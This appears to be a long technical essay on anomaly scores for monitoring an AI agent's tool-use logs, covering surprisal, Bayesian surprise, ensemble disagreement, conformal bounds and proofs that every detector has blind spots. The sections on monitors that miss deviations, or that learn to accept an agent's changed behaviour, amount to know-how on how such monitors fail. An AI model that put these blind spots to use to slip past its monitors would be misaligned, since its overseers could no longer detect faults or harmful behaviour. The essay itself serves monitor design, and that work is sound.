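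As with excess surprisal, a threshold of 5 bits flags every deletion, including the normal ones. Raising the threshold to 17 bits removes these false alarms and still catches step C, but it misses step B. No reference could prevent this, because a code length is never negative, so the score can't exceed the surprisal, which is 9.97 bits for a deletion. If an agent normally deletes something once in a thousand steps, a single deletion is only weak evidence of a fault, however harmful the deletion is. Stronger evidence has to accumulate over several steps.

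The designer can add further patterns to the code. Under the current code, an agent that only reads files scores −1.43 on every step without identifiers and never triggers an alarm. If the code for a record of fixed length reserves one bit for the case in which every tool choice is a read, each read saves 0.154 bits, and a record of 118 reads reaches the 17-bit threshold. The two-sided test needed 84 reads to reach its threshold of three standard deviations below expectation, which is less demanding than the 17-bit threshold.

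This code still uses 32 bits to encode a copy of an earlier identifier, as if it were new. Adding an option to point to one of the last 1,024 identifiers would reduce this to 10 bits for each copy. Each added option makes descriptions that use the other options slightly longer, because the code has to specify which option it is using, but the increase is small compared with the bits saved when the new option applies.

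### Patterns that compressors do not find

General-purpose compressors can find some of these patterns without a designer's help. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) explains that most popular compressors replace a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. The widely used program gzip usually searches only the last 32 kilobytes, enough for about 8,000 four-byte identifiers stored back to back. If a faulty generator repeats an identifier from further back, gzip treats it as new.

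Gzip misses much of the structure even in ordinary text. As of September 2026, the leading entry in a public benchmark compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia to 97 megabytes, while gzip compressed it to about 323, counting the size of the program in both cases. Any model that predicts the next symbol can work as a compressor, because a standard coding step turns its probabilities into bits. A large language model could therefore serve as a reference for text and capture far more of its patterns than gzip does.

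Hurwitz and colleagues also describe using a compressor in place of the monitor's own model. The compressor processes a set of normal records, then the same records with the new one added at the end. The increase in compressed size estimates the new record's surprisal, given the normal ones. Subtracting the new record's size when compressed alone would give a likelihood ratio using one program and no training. This works only if the relevant normal records fit within the compressor's window. Large language models compress text well but give unpredictable results when used to compare two texts joined together, probably because the joined text is unlike anything in their training data.

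There are patterns that none of these compressors can find. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a starting number, called a seed, into a long stream that looks random. If a fault makes it start from the same seed every morning, a compressor with a long enough memory can find the repetition. If the generator instead starts once from a seed that an attacker knows, nothing repeats, and a practical compressor needs about 32 bits for every 32-bit identifier. The Kolmogorov complexity of the whole stream is still tiny, since the program and the seed can reproduce it. To detect the fault, the designer would have to suspect that generator and include its possible seeds in the reference.

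## Uncertainty that more learning would remove

A reference model reveals a pattern only if its designer allowed for it. Another way to tell structure from noise is to let a model learn from the data and check whether its predictions improve. In the first section's example, an office's project number became predictable after enough records, but fresh identifiers never did. If a monitor could estimate how much of an input's surprisal further learning would remove, it could disregard the rest.

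### Surprise as a change of belief

Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure surprise by how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs. The observer can be a person or a program. It has a probability for each of several hypotheses about the source, and Bayes' rule turns these prior probabilities into posterior ones after an observation D. The Bayesian surprise of D is the KL divergence from the posterior to the prior:

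Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M | D) × log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)]

where the sum runs over the hypotheses M. An observation that leaves every probability unchanged has no Bayesian surprise, however improbable it was. This happens, for example, when D is equally unlikely under all the hypotheses.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the square brackets equals P(D | M) / P(D). Taking logarithms and averaging over the posterior splits the surprisal into two parts:

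surprisal of D = Bayesian surprise + average surprisal of D under the updated beliefs

The last term is the surprisal that would have remained even if the observer had held the new beliefs beforehand.

An example from *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone et al., 2016) shows the difference between surprisal and Bayesian surprise. A viewer turns on a television and finds static. Suppose the viewer gave this a probability of one in 1,000, and the picture has 1,000 pixels that are black or white at random. The first frame has a surprisal of about 1,010 bits. About 10 of them are Bayesian surprise, because the viewer is now practically sure that the set is showing static. Every later frame still has a surprisal of 1,000 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because it changes no belief.

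Itti and Baldi tested Bayesian surprise on eight people watching video clips. About 72% of the viewers' gaze shifts went to places with above-average surprise, and the measure predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next-best measure, which detected outliers. These results are about human attention and don't show that the measure finds faults.

In the running example, suppose the monitor's two hypotheses are that the identifier generator works and that it produces only zeros. The fault has a prior probability of one in a million.

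| Step | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read, three fresh identifiers | 96.2 | 0.0 | 96.2 |
| B: delete, no identifiers | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| C: read, three all-zero identifiers | 20.1 | 19.9 | 0.2 |
| C again | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Step C stands out because one of the monitor's hypotheses explains it. The deletion scores zero because it is equally probable under both hypotheses. When step C happens again, it also scores zero, since the monitor already classifies the generator as broken. An alarm based on Bayesian surprise would therefore sound when a fault began and stay silent while it continued.

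Itti and Baldi call their definition the only consistent one, but *Novelty or Surprise?* questions whether it is the only or the best Bayesian account. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) instead uses the divergence from the prior to the posterior. Under that definition, the first step C would score 76 bits rather than 20, so a threshold chosen for one definition can't be used for the other.

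Beliefs also become harder to change as data accumulate. *Of bits and wows* (Baldi and Itti, 2010) found that Bayesian surprise falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Suppose a monitor is learning how often the agent deletes files and starts by treating every rate as equally likely. After 1,000 steps with one deletion, another deletion has a Bayesian surprise of 0.33 bits. After a million steps with 1,000 deletions, another has only 0.0007 bits, although its surprisal is still about 10 bits. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) warns that this resistance to change can hide rare but meaningful anomalies. One remedy it describes is to compare the current beliefs with those of a learner that starts from a flat prior, so that a long history no longer weakens the response.

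Expected events can also register as surprise. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that an observation can narrow an observer's beliefs by confirming them, which makes the divergence between the old and new beliefs positive. So the monitor needs a threshold above zero.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Keeping a probability for every possible version of a large neural network is too expensive. A common substitute is an ensemble, a handful of separately trained models that stand in for the hypotheses. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, examine the standard way to divide an ensemble's uncertainty:

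entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement

Disagreement is the average KL divergence from each member's prediction to the averaged prediction. The usual interpretation is that the average entropy is irreducible and the disagreement is reducible. The table applies the formula to two models that predict a coin toss.

| Probability of heads under the two models | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
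|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The averaged prediction is 50/50 in every row, so the total uncertainty cannot distinguish the rows. If the two models are equally probable hypotheses, their disagreement is the Bayesian surprise expected from the next toss. One toss yields 1 bit when the models are certain of opposite answers, because it reveals which is right, but no toss can favour either model when both predict 50/50.

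But the formula compares the models only with each other, not with the coin's true odds. Tomov and colleagues point out that if the coin is fair, the two models that are certain of opposite answers average to the correct prediction. More tosses would make the models agree, but wouldn't improve the averaged prediction. Conversely, if the coin always lands heads, two models that say 50/50 agree, but learning could remove the whole bit of uncertainty.

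### The noisy television

Researchers on curiosity in learning agents have tested these ideas at length, because an agent that rewards itself for prediction errors can get stuck watching static. The reason is simple. Suppose the next observation is the sum of a learnable part g and random noise ε with an average of zero, and the model predicts f. The expected squared error is then

‖g − f‖² + average of ‖ε‖²

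Learning shrinks only the first term. Once the agent has learned the predictable parts of its surroundings, nearly all its reward comes from the noise. Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on itself. In the second case, the agent can produce its own reward at any time.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error in 1991, and in the same year proposed rewarding the improvement in a model's predictions instead. According to *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), work from 1995 rewarded the divergence between beliefs before and after an observation, ten years before Baldi and Itti called this divergence Bayesian surprise.

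Hou and colleagues' method, learning-progress monitoring, uses two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other learns to estimate the error the first would have made before its latest update. The reward is this estimated error minus the current predictor's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. For pure noise, the two errors are about equal, so the reward is close to zero. Under assumptions that include Gaussian noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the Bayesian surprise, and that one is zero exactly when the other is.

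The simplest test used handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With the proposed method, the rewards for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A competing method that estimates the noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps, and until then it gave higher rewards for the random transition. EDT, which rewards observations unlike those in the agent's memory, gave higher rewards for the random transition throughout.

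In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, EDT explored slightly more than learning-progress monitoring when there was no noise. Learning-progress monitoring did best when one wall showed static, reaching 1,434 places, and when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph, reaching 1,340.

Noise should in principle not affect ensemble disagreement, but the models' predictions can differ on noisy observations until they have enough data to learn the average. In a simulation of a car on a hilly track without noise, an agent rewarded for disagreement covered 91% of the possible positions and speeds, compared with 77% for learning-progress monitoring. When the agent could trigger random observations, coverage fell to 61% and 67% respectively. Coverage with learning-progress monitoring varied widely over the five runs, so its lead under noise is uncertain.

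The method also scored highest in four of six Atari settings (three games, each with and without noise). In *Space Invaders*, noise lowered its score by 3.9%, while the score of the method that had done best without noise fell to zero.

In *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026), the reward is instead the predictor's current error minus an estimate of the error that would remain after training had finished. A second network, the critic, estimates this noise floor. After each update of the predictor, the critic trains on the updated predictor's error on the same observation.

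The test environment for the method is a 30-by-30 grid of cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The agent moves for 35,000 steps, and the score is the predictor's final error on the left half. Predicting 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of 7.07.

| Reward | Final error, average of five runs |
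|---|---|
| Error above the true noise floor | 1.736 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.858 |
| Novelty of the agent's position | 2.220 |
| None (random moves) | 2.348 |
| Improvement after one update | 2.939 |
| Rarity of visits | 5.588 |
| Novelty of the pixel pattern | 6.842 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.114 |

The two novelty rewards come from Random Network Distillation, which trains one network to imitate a second network whose random weights stay fixed, and treats poor imitation as novelty. Rewarding raw prediction error did no better than predicting 0.5 everywhere, because the agent spent its time among the random patterns. Rewarding the improvement after a single update was worse than moving at random, because one noisy sample is a poor measure of progress. Hou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and also replaced single measurements with a learned average. The evidence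 for the critic is narrower than the evidence for learning-progress monitoring, because Bhaskara and Wang used only this grid and did not test ensembles.

Bhaskara and Wang note that for a model that predicts probabilities, the noise floor is the conditional entropy. Their reward then resembles excess surprisal, except that excess surprisal subtracts the model's own expected surprisal. If a model spreads its probability evenly over all 32-bit project numbers, its expected and actual surprisal are both 32 bits, so the excess is zero, even though learning the number could remove all 32 bits. A critic's estimate should eventually fall to zero for the project number and stay at 32 bits for fresh identifiers, but this takes time. In the grid, the critic's estimate for the learnable cells rose at first and fell only as the predictor improved.

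### Separating the two in language models

A language model can be uncertain about the next word because it lacks a fact or because many words would fit. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to identify the cases of missing knowledge. For example, a model that is unsure which country has Vänern as its largest lake could learn the answer. But "lakes", "landscapes" and "cities" are all reasonable words to follow "Sweden has beautiful".

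Nobody knows the true distribution of text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for it. When the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of open models, was uncertain about a token, they ran the 65-billion-parameter version on the same text. If the larger model's entropy was close to zero, they labelled the smaller model's uncertainty reducible. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the smaller model's internal activations, to predict the label without running the larger model.

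The probes' AUROC was above 0.9 on new Wikipedia articles and above 0.8 on computer code, which they had not been trained on. The smaller and larger models tend to be uncertain about the same tokens, so a probe could have done well just by copying the smaller model's entropy. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues trained separate probes on tokens for which the smaller model had nearly equal entropy. They also balanced the classes for each preceding token.

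These figures come from favourable tests, which had equal numbers of both classes and left out borderline cases. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that on realistic data the classifiers still miss too many cases to be practical. The labels also depend on the larger model. If neither model has learned a fact, the smaller model's uncertainty about it is labelled irreducible.

A second method, which doesn't need the larger model, puts a completed sentence, such as one that places Vänern in Sweden, before the unfinished one and measures how strongly the model then repeats the answer. A model should copy more readily when it lacks a fact than when many answers are possible. The method's AUROC was about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for entropy alone. It failed on Pythia, a different model family, which tends to repeat earlier text in both cases.

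Tomov and colleagues tested common uncertainty estimators on questions with several valid answers, such as naming one component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen). They estimated the correct distribution from how often Wikipedia states each answer, and defined reducible uncertainty as the KL divergence from this distribution to the model's. They scored each estimator by the chance that it correctly ranks two questions by reducible uncertainty, so random guessing scores 0.5.

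The estimators scored between 0.65 and 0.91 on questions with one right answer, but only between 0.49 and 0.67 on two sets that included ambiguous questions. The score of an ensemble of three language models fell from about 0.86 to 0.50 on one of those sets and 0.59 on the other. When many answers were valid, some estimators tended to rank questions in reverse.

The results on single-answer questions are good because, when only one answer is correct, the reducible uncertainty equals the surprisal of that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely must give the right answer a low probability, so high entropy implies ignorance. When several answers are valid, the same spread may be exactly right. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of the prediction alone can distinguish these cases. For example, a 50/50 prediction for a coin flip has no reducible uncertainty if the coin is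 fair and 1 bit if it always lands heads.

This proof doesn't cover probes of a model's internal activations, but the probes also did poorly, scoring between 0.56 and 0.65 on the ambiguous sets. The higher scores in Ahdritz and colleagues' study don't contradict this, because their reducible class contained only tokens for which the larger model had almost no uncertainty, which is close to having a single right answer. They excluded cases where several continuations are valid and the smaller model gives them the wrong probabilities. Tomov and colleagues' reference standard is also questionable, since nobody has shown that a perfect language model would match the frequencies in Wikipedia, though the standard changed little in most cases when they used other bodies of text.

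*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost et al., 2026) compares the answers of language models from different companies. One score measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ. Another measures how much more similar those answers are to each other than to other models' answers. The second score can detect when a model confidently repeats one wrong answer.

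Adding the disagreement score to the spread of a model's own answers worked better than using the spread alone. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A larger comparison of five small models measured how well each score works for choosing which answers to withhold. The sum was best on all ten tasks, while disagreement alone did worse than the spread on seven.

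So the benefit came from adding two kinds of uncertainty, but a monitor needs to separate them. Hamidieh and colleagues call the spread of a model's answers aleatoric, but the answers may also vary because the model lacks a fact. Disagreement was most useful for questions with one correct answer, and much less informative for summarizing news articles, where many different summaries are acceptable.

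### Whether ignorance should raise an alarm

The case for using these estimates in a monitor rests on three premises:

- A well-trained model has learned everything predictable about normal operation, so the unpredictability that remains there is irreducible.
- The estimate of reducible uncertainty rises when something unfamiliar happens.
- The events about which the model is most ignorant are the ones that deserve an alarm.

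Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on the model and the information it receives. For example, the digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, although a short program can generate them. Itti and Baldi list missing information and limited computing resources as sources of uncertainty alongside true randomness. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that their noise floor includes any error their particular network cannot learn to avoid.

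Events can seem random because a monitor lacks information, and supplying it can change their surprisal without any change to the model. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 deletions by the agent in the running example follow a user's request, and the agent always deletes when asked. A monitor that records only tool names gives every deletion a surprisal of 9.97 bits, and further training won't change that. If the monitor also reads the requests, requested deletions have a surprisal of zero and unrequested ones about 20 bits.

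The models in an ensemble may also agree about something unfamiliar. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models with similar training data or designs can make the same mistakes, and that their disagreement then understates how much they have left to learn. The image models of 2018 hint at this problem, since five separately trained Glow models all seem to have assigned high likelihood to images of house numbers.

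A more basic limitation for monitoring is that the standard formula uses only the predictions that the members make before an event, so the disagreement score is the same whether a read or a delete follows. To react to what happened, the monitor has to compare the members' surprisals afterwards or compute the Bayesian surprise. Even these measures cannot separate step A from step C if every member rates all identifiers as equally likely.

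The weakest premise is that ignorance justifies an alarm. When a company installs a new tool, a monitor may be unable to predict how the agent will use it, even though nothing is wrong. A rare deletion can be destructive even when the monitor knows its exact probability and has nothing more to learn. Ignorance is reason enough for a language model to withhold an answer to a question, but a monitor that encounters an unfamiliar event should collect more information and raise an alarm only if there is also evidence that the event is harmful.

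Continued learning can also hide a change in the agent's behaviour, because the monitor learns to predict the new behaviour. If the agent starts deleting in one step out of ten and the monitor relearns from the latest 1,000 steps, then after 1,000 such steps a deletion has a surprisal of only 3.3 bits. The monitor's owner can avoid this by freezing the original model and training a copy on recent records. If the copy predicts later records much better than the original does, the agent's behaviour has changed in a way that can be learned. The copy must not have trained on those later records, because a large enough copy could memorize even random identifiers.

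## What no detector can see without further assumptions

Each correction described so far catches some deviations and misses others. This is unavoidable, because any score a monitor can compute from a single input is useless against some deviations, even if the monitor knows the distribution of normal inputs exactly.

### Why every score has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues prove that for almost any score, some source other than the normal one produces exactly the same scores. Their only condition is that different normal inputs sometimes share a score. The proof constructs such a source:

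1. Sort the normal inputs into groups with equal scores.
2. Keep the total probability of each group unchanged.
3. Within at least one group, move probability from some inputs to others.

The new source differs from the normal one, but each score occurs equally often under both. The monitor therefore flags the same share of inputs from both sources, whichever scores it flags. Its detection rate equals its false positive rate, and its AUROC is 0.5.

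Step C of the running example is an extreme case. A healthy generator makes all 2³² identifiers equally likely, so they have the same surprisal and form one group. The broken generator puts all of the group's probability on the identifier zero.

A different score has a different blind spot. Counting the ones in an identifier catches the zeros, but it misses a faulty generator that draws a random identifier and then sorts its bits so that all the ones come first. The number of ones varies exactly as it should, although the generator can produce only 33 different identifiers. Combining several scores shrinks the groups of inputs that share a score but doesn't remove the problem. Even if every input had its own score, the monitor would still have to accept some inputs, and it would never catch a source that produced only those.

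Suppose a generator can get stuck on any one of the 2³² identifiers. A monitor that flags a share α of all identifiers catches exactly a share α of these faults, whichever identifiers it flags. Flagging only zero catches just one of the 4.3 billion possible faults, but it is still a good test because real generators get stuck on zero far more often than on an arbitrary number. Engineers know this from what they have learned about faults, and no amount of data from healthy generators would have shown it.

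Good benchmark results are compatible with the theorem, because it doesn't imply that any particular deviation escapes every score, or that the deviations a score misses are likely to occur. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors makes sense only after someone has specified which deviations they should catch.

### A generator with too few seeds

Watching for longer reveals many faults that can't be detected from a single input. For example, a generator stuck on one value can be detected when its second identifier repeats the first. But if the monitor scores a whole record at once, the record is a single input and the theorem applies again.

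A real fault of this kind affected Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system. In 2008 its security team disclosed that Debian's OpenSSL package had been producing predictable cryptographic keys since September 2006. The software seeded its random number generator only with the process ID, a small number that the system gives to each running program. This left only 32,767 possible streams of random numbers for each of three types of processor, so a key of a given type and length had only about 15 bits' worth of possible values on any one type.

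A single weak key had no visible defect, so recognising one required knowing about the specific fault. Comparing keys could have revealed the fault, since a little over 200 keys of the same kind have a 50% chance of containing a duplicate if the process IDs are evenly spread. Once engineers knew the cause, they generated the weak keys themselves and published blacklists, and updated software rejected the listed keys.

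### What normal data can guarantee

Normal data alone can limit false alarms. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that works with any score. The monitor's owner sets aside n normal cases that the model did not train on and compares each new case with them:

p = (1 + number of these cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If the new case is normal and comes from the same source as the others, p is at or below a threshold t with probability at most t. With 999 cases set aside, the smallest possible p is 0.001, so a guaranteed false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 requires 99,999 cases. This guarantee holds on average over possible sets of normal cases. Bates and colleagues also derive a bound on the false positive rate that holds, with a chosen level of confidence, for the particular set the owner has.

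*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead bounds the share of alarms that are false. The bound holds at every threshold at once, whatever mixture of sources the abnormal cases come from. But neither guarantee limits how many abnormal cases the monitor misses. If abnormal cases get the same scores as normal ones, both guarantees still hold even though the monitor is no better than guessing.

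To guarantee detection, the designer has to assume something about the abnormal cases beyond the fact that the normal source never produces them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves this with an example in which the correct detector accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. No finite sample of normal numbers is enough to identify that exception.

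Detection becomes learnable if abnormal cases always lie more than a known distance from anything normal. The monitor can then accept whatever lies within that distance of a normal example without ever accepting an abnormal case, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects more examples. If the normal region also has a known maximum size, Garov and Chaudhuri can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Detection is also learnable if the sources do not overlap and there is a limit on how sharply the density of either can change.

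Another way to supply an assumption is to show the detector examples of what it should catch. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a detector that must eventually decide whether a language model ever produces false statements. They prove that correct examples alone are not enough for most collections of possible truths. For instance, the true statements might be all whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit. The limit could always be the largest number the detector has seen so far, so it can't tell whether larger numbers are true. If the examples also include labelled false statements, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. These results concern detectors that must settle on the right answer in every possible case, so they don't establish how accurate a practical detector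 can be.

Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of training on images, training PixelCNN++ to give clothing a high likelihood and handwritten digits a low one. The AUROC for telling the two apart rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The test used digits, which the model had learned to reject, so the result doesn't show whether such training helps with other unfamiliar images.

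### When normal and abnormal behaviour overlap

Many harmful acts are ones that a healthy system also performs. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an abnormal source sometimes produces inputs that the normal source can also produce, every test makes some errors. Suppose again that the agent in the running example starts deleting in one step out of ten.

| Tool | Normal agent | Changed agent | Overlap (the smaller of the two) |
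|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 0.899 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Write | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Delete | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.901 |

The two agents' behaviour overlaps by 90.1%, so any test of a single tool choice has a detection rate at most 9.9 percentage points above its false positive rate. The highest possible AUROC is 0.55, which plain surprisal reaches because it ranks the three tools in the best order. A better model cannot raise this limit, but detection can improve with a longer record because the overlap shrinks as steps accumulate.

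When normal and abnormal behavior overlap, a wrong model can outperform a perfect one. Suppose instead that the agent only reads files. A perfect model gives reads the lowest surprisal, so the AUROC for one step is 0.45. A model that mistakenly treated reads as the rarest action would reach 0.55. In general, Zhang and colleagues construct such a model by dividing the normal density by the abnormal density and rescaling. Inputs with low density under this model are the ones most likely under the abnormal source relative to the normal one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more abnormal inputs at the same false positive rate.

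They also demonstrated this with images. They used a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the normal source, so that they knew the true density exactly, then briefly trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 pictures that the first model had generated. The smaller model fitted new pictures from the source worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected celebrities' faces slightly better (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96), because its errors raised the surprisal of faces more than that of normal pictures. A better fit to normal data therefore does not reliably mean better detection of a given deviation.

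Zhang and colleagues consider these consequences implausible for pairs like CIFAR-10 and house numbers, and take this as evidence that such sources do not overlap. But the unavoidable error can be negligible even when sources do overlap. The two Gaussians in the 3,072-dimensional example overlap everywhere, since each can produce any point, yet a test that knows both would almost never confuse them. The theorem rules out perfect detection but allows an error rate too small to matter in practice.

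### Density depends on how the data are recorded

The distance that Garov and Chaudhuri's detector needs depends on the units and coordinates of the data, and so does density. Le Lan and Dinh build a general argument on this:

- The verdict on an event should not depend on how someone recorded it, if one can convert between the two forms of record without loss.
- Such conversions change densities and can reverse their order, as with the tiles recorded by side or by area.
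- Density alone therefore cannot define what counts as an anomaly.

The first premise is a principle for the ideal case of unlimited data and model capacity. Le Lan and Dinh compare it with classification. A photograph of a cat shows a cat whether the file stores pixels or compressed data, so an ideal classifier would give the same answer for both.

Converting a sensor's readings to a new scale can remove all the information from their density. Suppose normal readings follow a bell curve, and an engineer replaces each reading with the share of normal readings below it. A reading at the mean becomes 0.5, and one four standard deviations above it becomes 0.99997. The original density was about 3,000 times lower at the second reading than at the first, but the converted normal readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 everywhere. A typicality test, which compares a reading's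 surprisal with the entropy, then passes every possible reading because both are always zero.

The same conversion works for many measurements. The engineer converts the first one, then converts each later one by comparing it with normal cases that match on all the earlier ones. The high reading still appears as 0.99997, but only someone who already knows that values near 1 are dangerous can recognise it.

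Le Lan and Dinh go further and show that changing a single coordinate can give the points almost any continuous ranking by density. Even if the overall distribution is fixed in advance, a conversion in two or more dimensions can swap the densities of any two points. It rotates a small region that contains both points, with the rotation fading to zero at the region's edge. Training a flow so that its codes follow a Gaussian therefore does not determine which inputs end up near the centre.

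Zhang and colleagues reply that an input the normal source never produces has zero density in every coordinate system, so no change of coordinates can hide it. This works for events that a rule forbids, provided the normal software obeys the rule. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data makes every image possible, and that in general nobody knows whether anomalies lie outside the range of normal data. In monitoring, anomalies often lie within that range, since a healthy agent also deletes files occasionally.

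One could also object to the first premise on the grounds that nobody would record a sensor's readings in a form that erases their density, and that engineers often choose units because they are meaningful. Le Lan and Dinh agree that people rarely design features to defeat a monitor, but they argue that decisions made for other purposes, such as how to tune a camera, usually determine the form of the data. A density score can work well in a suitable form, but calling the form suitable is an assumption about anomalies. The likelihood ratios of an earlier section do not depend on coordinates, though they require an explicit guess about the rival source.

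### Choosing the fields of a log

Tool names and bytes have probabilities rather than densities, and renaming them changes nothing. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their conversions don't carry over directly to such data. But somebody still has to decide which events count as the same, for example by choosing how to split text into tokens. Different choices for the running example give different scores:

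| What the log records | Surprisal of a read | Surprisal of a delete |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | 0.15 | 9.97 |
| The tool, and for reads also which of 10,000 equally likely files | 13.44 | 9.97 |
| Only whether the step changed any files | 0.15 | 3.31 |

The agent behaves identically in all three rows. In the second row, every read looks more unusual than a deletion, and in the third, a deletion looks the same as a write.

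A well-chosen summary can also solve a problem that no score based on the raw surprisal could. Suppose the log records whether each identifier is zero instead of the identifier itself. A fresh identifier almost always produces "not zero", which has a surprisal close to 0 bits, while "zero" still has 32. Step A then scores 0.15 bits and step C 96.15, so a plain surprisal monitor detects the broken generator. However, the log can no longer show whether the agent copied an earlier identifier.

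### Learnable structure and computing power

Even with the right records, a monitor may lack the computing power to find a pattern in them. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the division between pattern and noise depends on how much computation an observer can afford. The observer may use any program that assigns probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and chooses the program P that minimises

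length of P in bits + average surprisal of the data under P

Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, is the length of the chosen program. It measures how much structure an observer with this time limit can usefully extract. The remaining average surprisal is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer.

For example, suppose 1,000 log records all contain the same 32-bit project number, and each also has a fresh 32-bit identifier. A program can store the project number once, using 32 bits, and save 32 bits in every record, so the number adds about 32 bits to epiplexity. No program can predict the identifiers, so they add 32,000 bits to time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues use a similar example, a configuration file full of random access keys, to illustrate data with much randomness and little to learn.

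Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate both quantities by training neural networks. The surprisal that remains after training estimates the time-bounded entropy. The surprisal above that level during training, summed over the training data, gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. A more rigorous method trains one network on another's output and sums the divergence between them. This method is usually two to ten times slower and typically gives values several times smaller, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

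The clearest experiments used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. In each round, all cells change at once, each according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The networks were given a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 rounds. The starting row completely determines the answer, so a predictor with unlimited computation would have no uncertainty.

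| Rule | What the network learned | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | a simple repeating pattern, almost at once | low | low |
| 30 | nothing | low | the maximum |
| 54 | more and more, as training continued | high | medium |

Missing information and missing computation can look alike. In another experiment, networks saw a row of 32 cells with some of them hidden and had to predict the row after four rounds of rule 30. With h cells hidden, the surprisal fell to h bits, the least possible, but the computation needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially with h. This suggests that the networks were in effect trying every combination of hidden cells. Before the surprisal reached its minimum, an observer would have overestimated how much of it was irreducible.

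More computation usually reveals more structure, but not always. Networks that predicted rule 54 directly learned increasingly complicated shortcuts. Beyond a certain compute budget, networks that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and their estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had found the short rule behind the patterns.

The order of the data also matters. Putting the final position before the moves in chess records made them harder to predict than the usual order did, and raised their epiplexity. Networks trained on the reordered records were better at judging who was ahead in a position, but no better at chess puzzles. Among the natural data compared, text had the most epiplexity and small photographs had the least. More than 99% of the information in the photographs counted as random.

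Epiplexity measures how much structure a body of data contains, whether or not that structure is normal. Ordinary text contains a great deal of structure, so epiplexity is not an anomaly score. Its main use for monitoring is to show that "irreducible" has to mean irreducible for an observer with given resources.

### Lawful output that looks random

A cryptographic pseudorandom generator is an extreme case. It expands a random seed of k bits into n bits of output that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any efficient observer, the output has nearly n bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Its ordinary entropy is at most k bits, because the seed determines the entire output.

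Suppose a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator uses a 256-bit seed to produce a million 32-bit identifiers. They contain at most 256 bits of true randomness, but an efficient monitor without the seed would measure about 32 million bits. More training data would not help, because a model that learned to predict the identifiers could efficiently distinguish them from random ones, which a secure generator makes infeasible. This argument assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also describes what happens as seeds grow longer, so it gives no exact guarantee for 256 bits.

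Weaker generators look random to some observers and not to others. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on permuted congruential generators. These generators update a hidden number by simple arithmetic, scramble it before output, and are built to pass statistical tests of randomness. NumPy, a popular numerical computing library, uses a large version of one by default.

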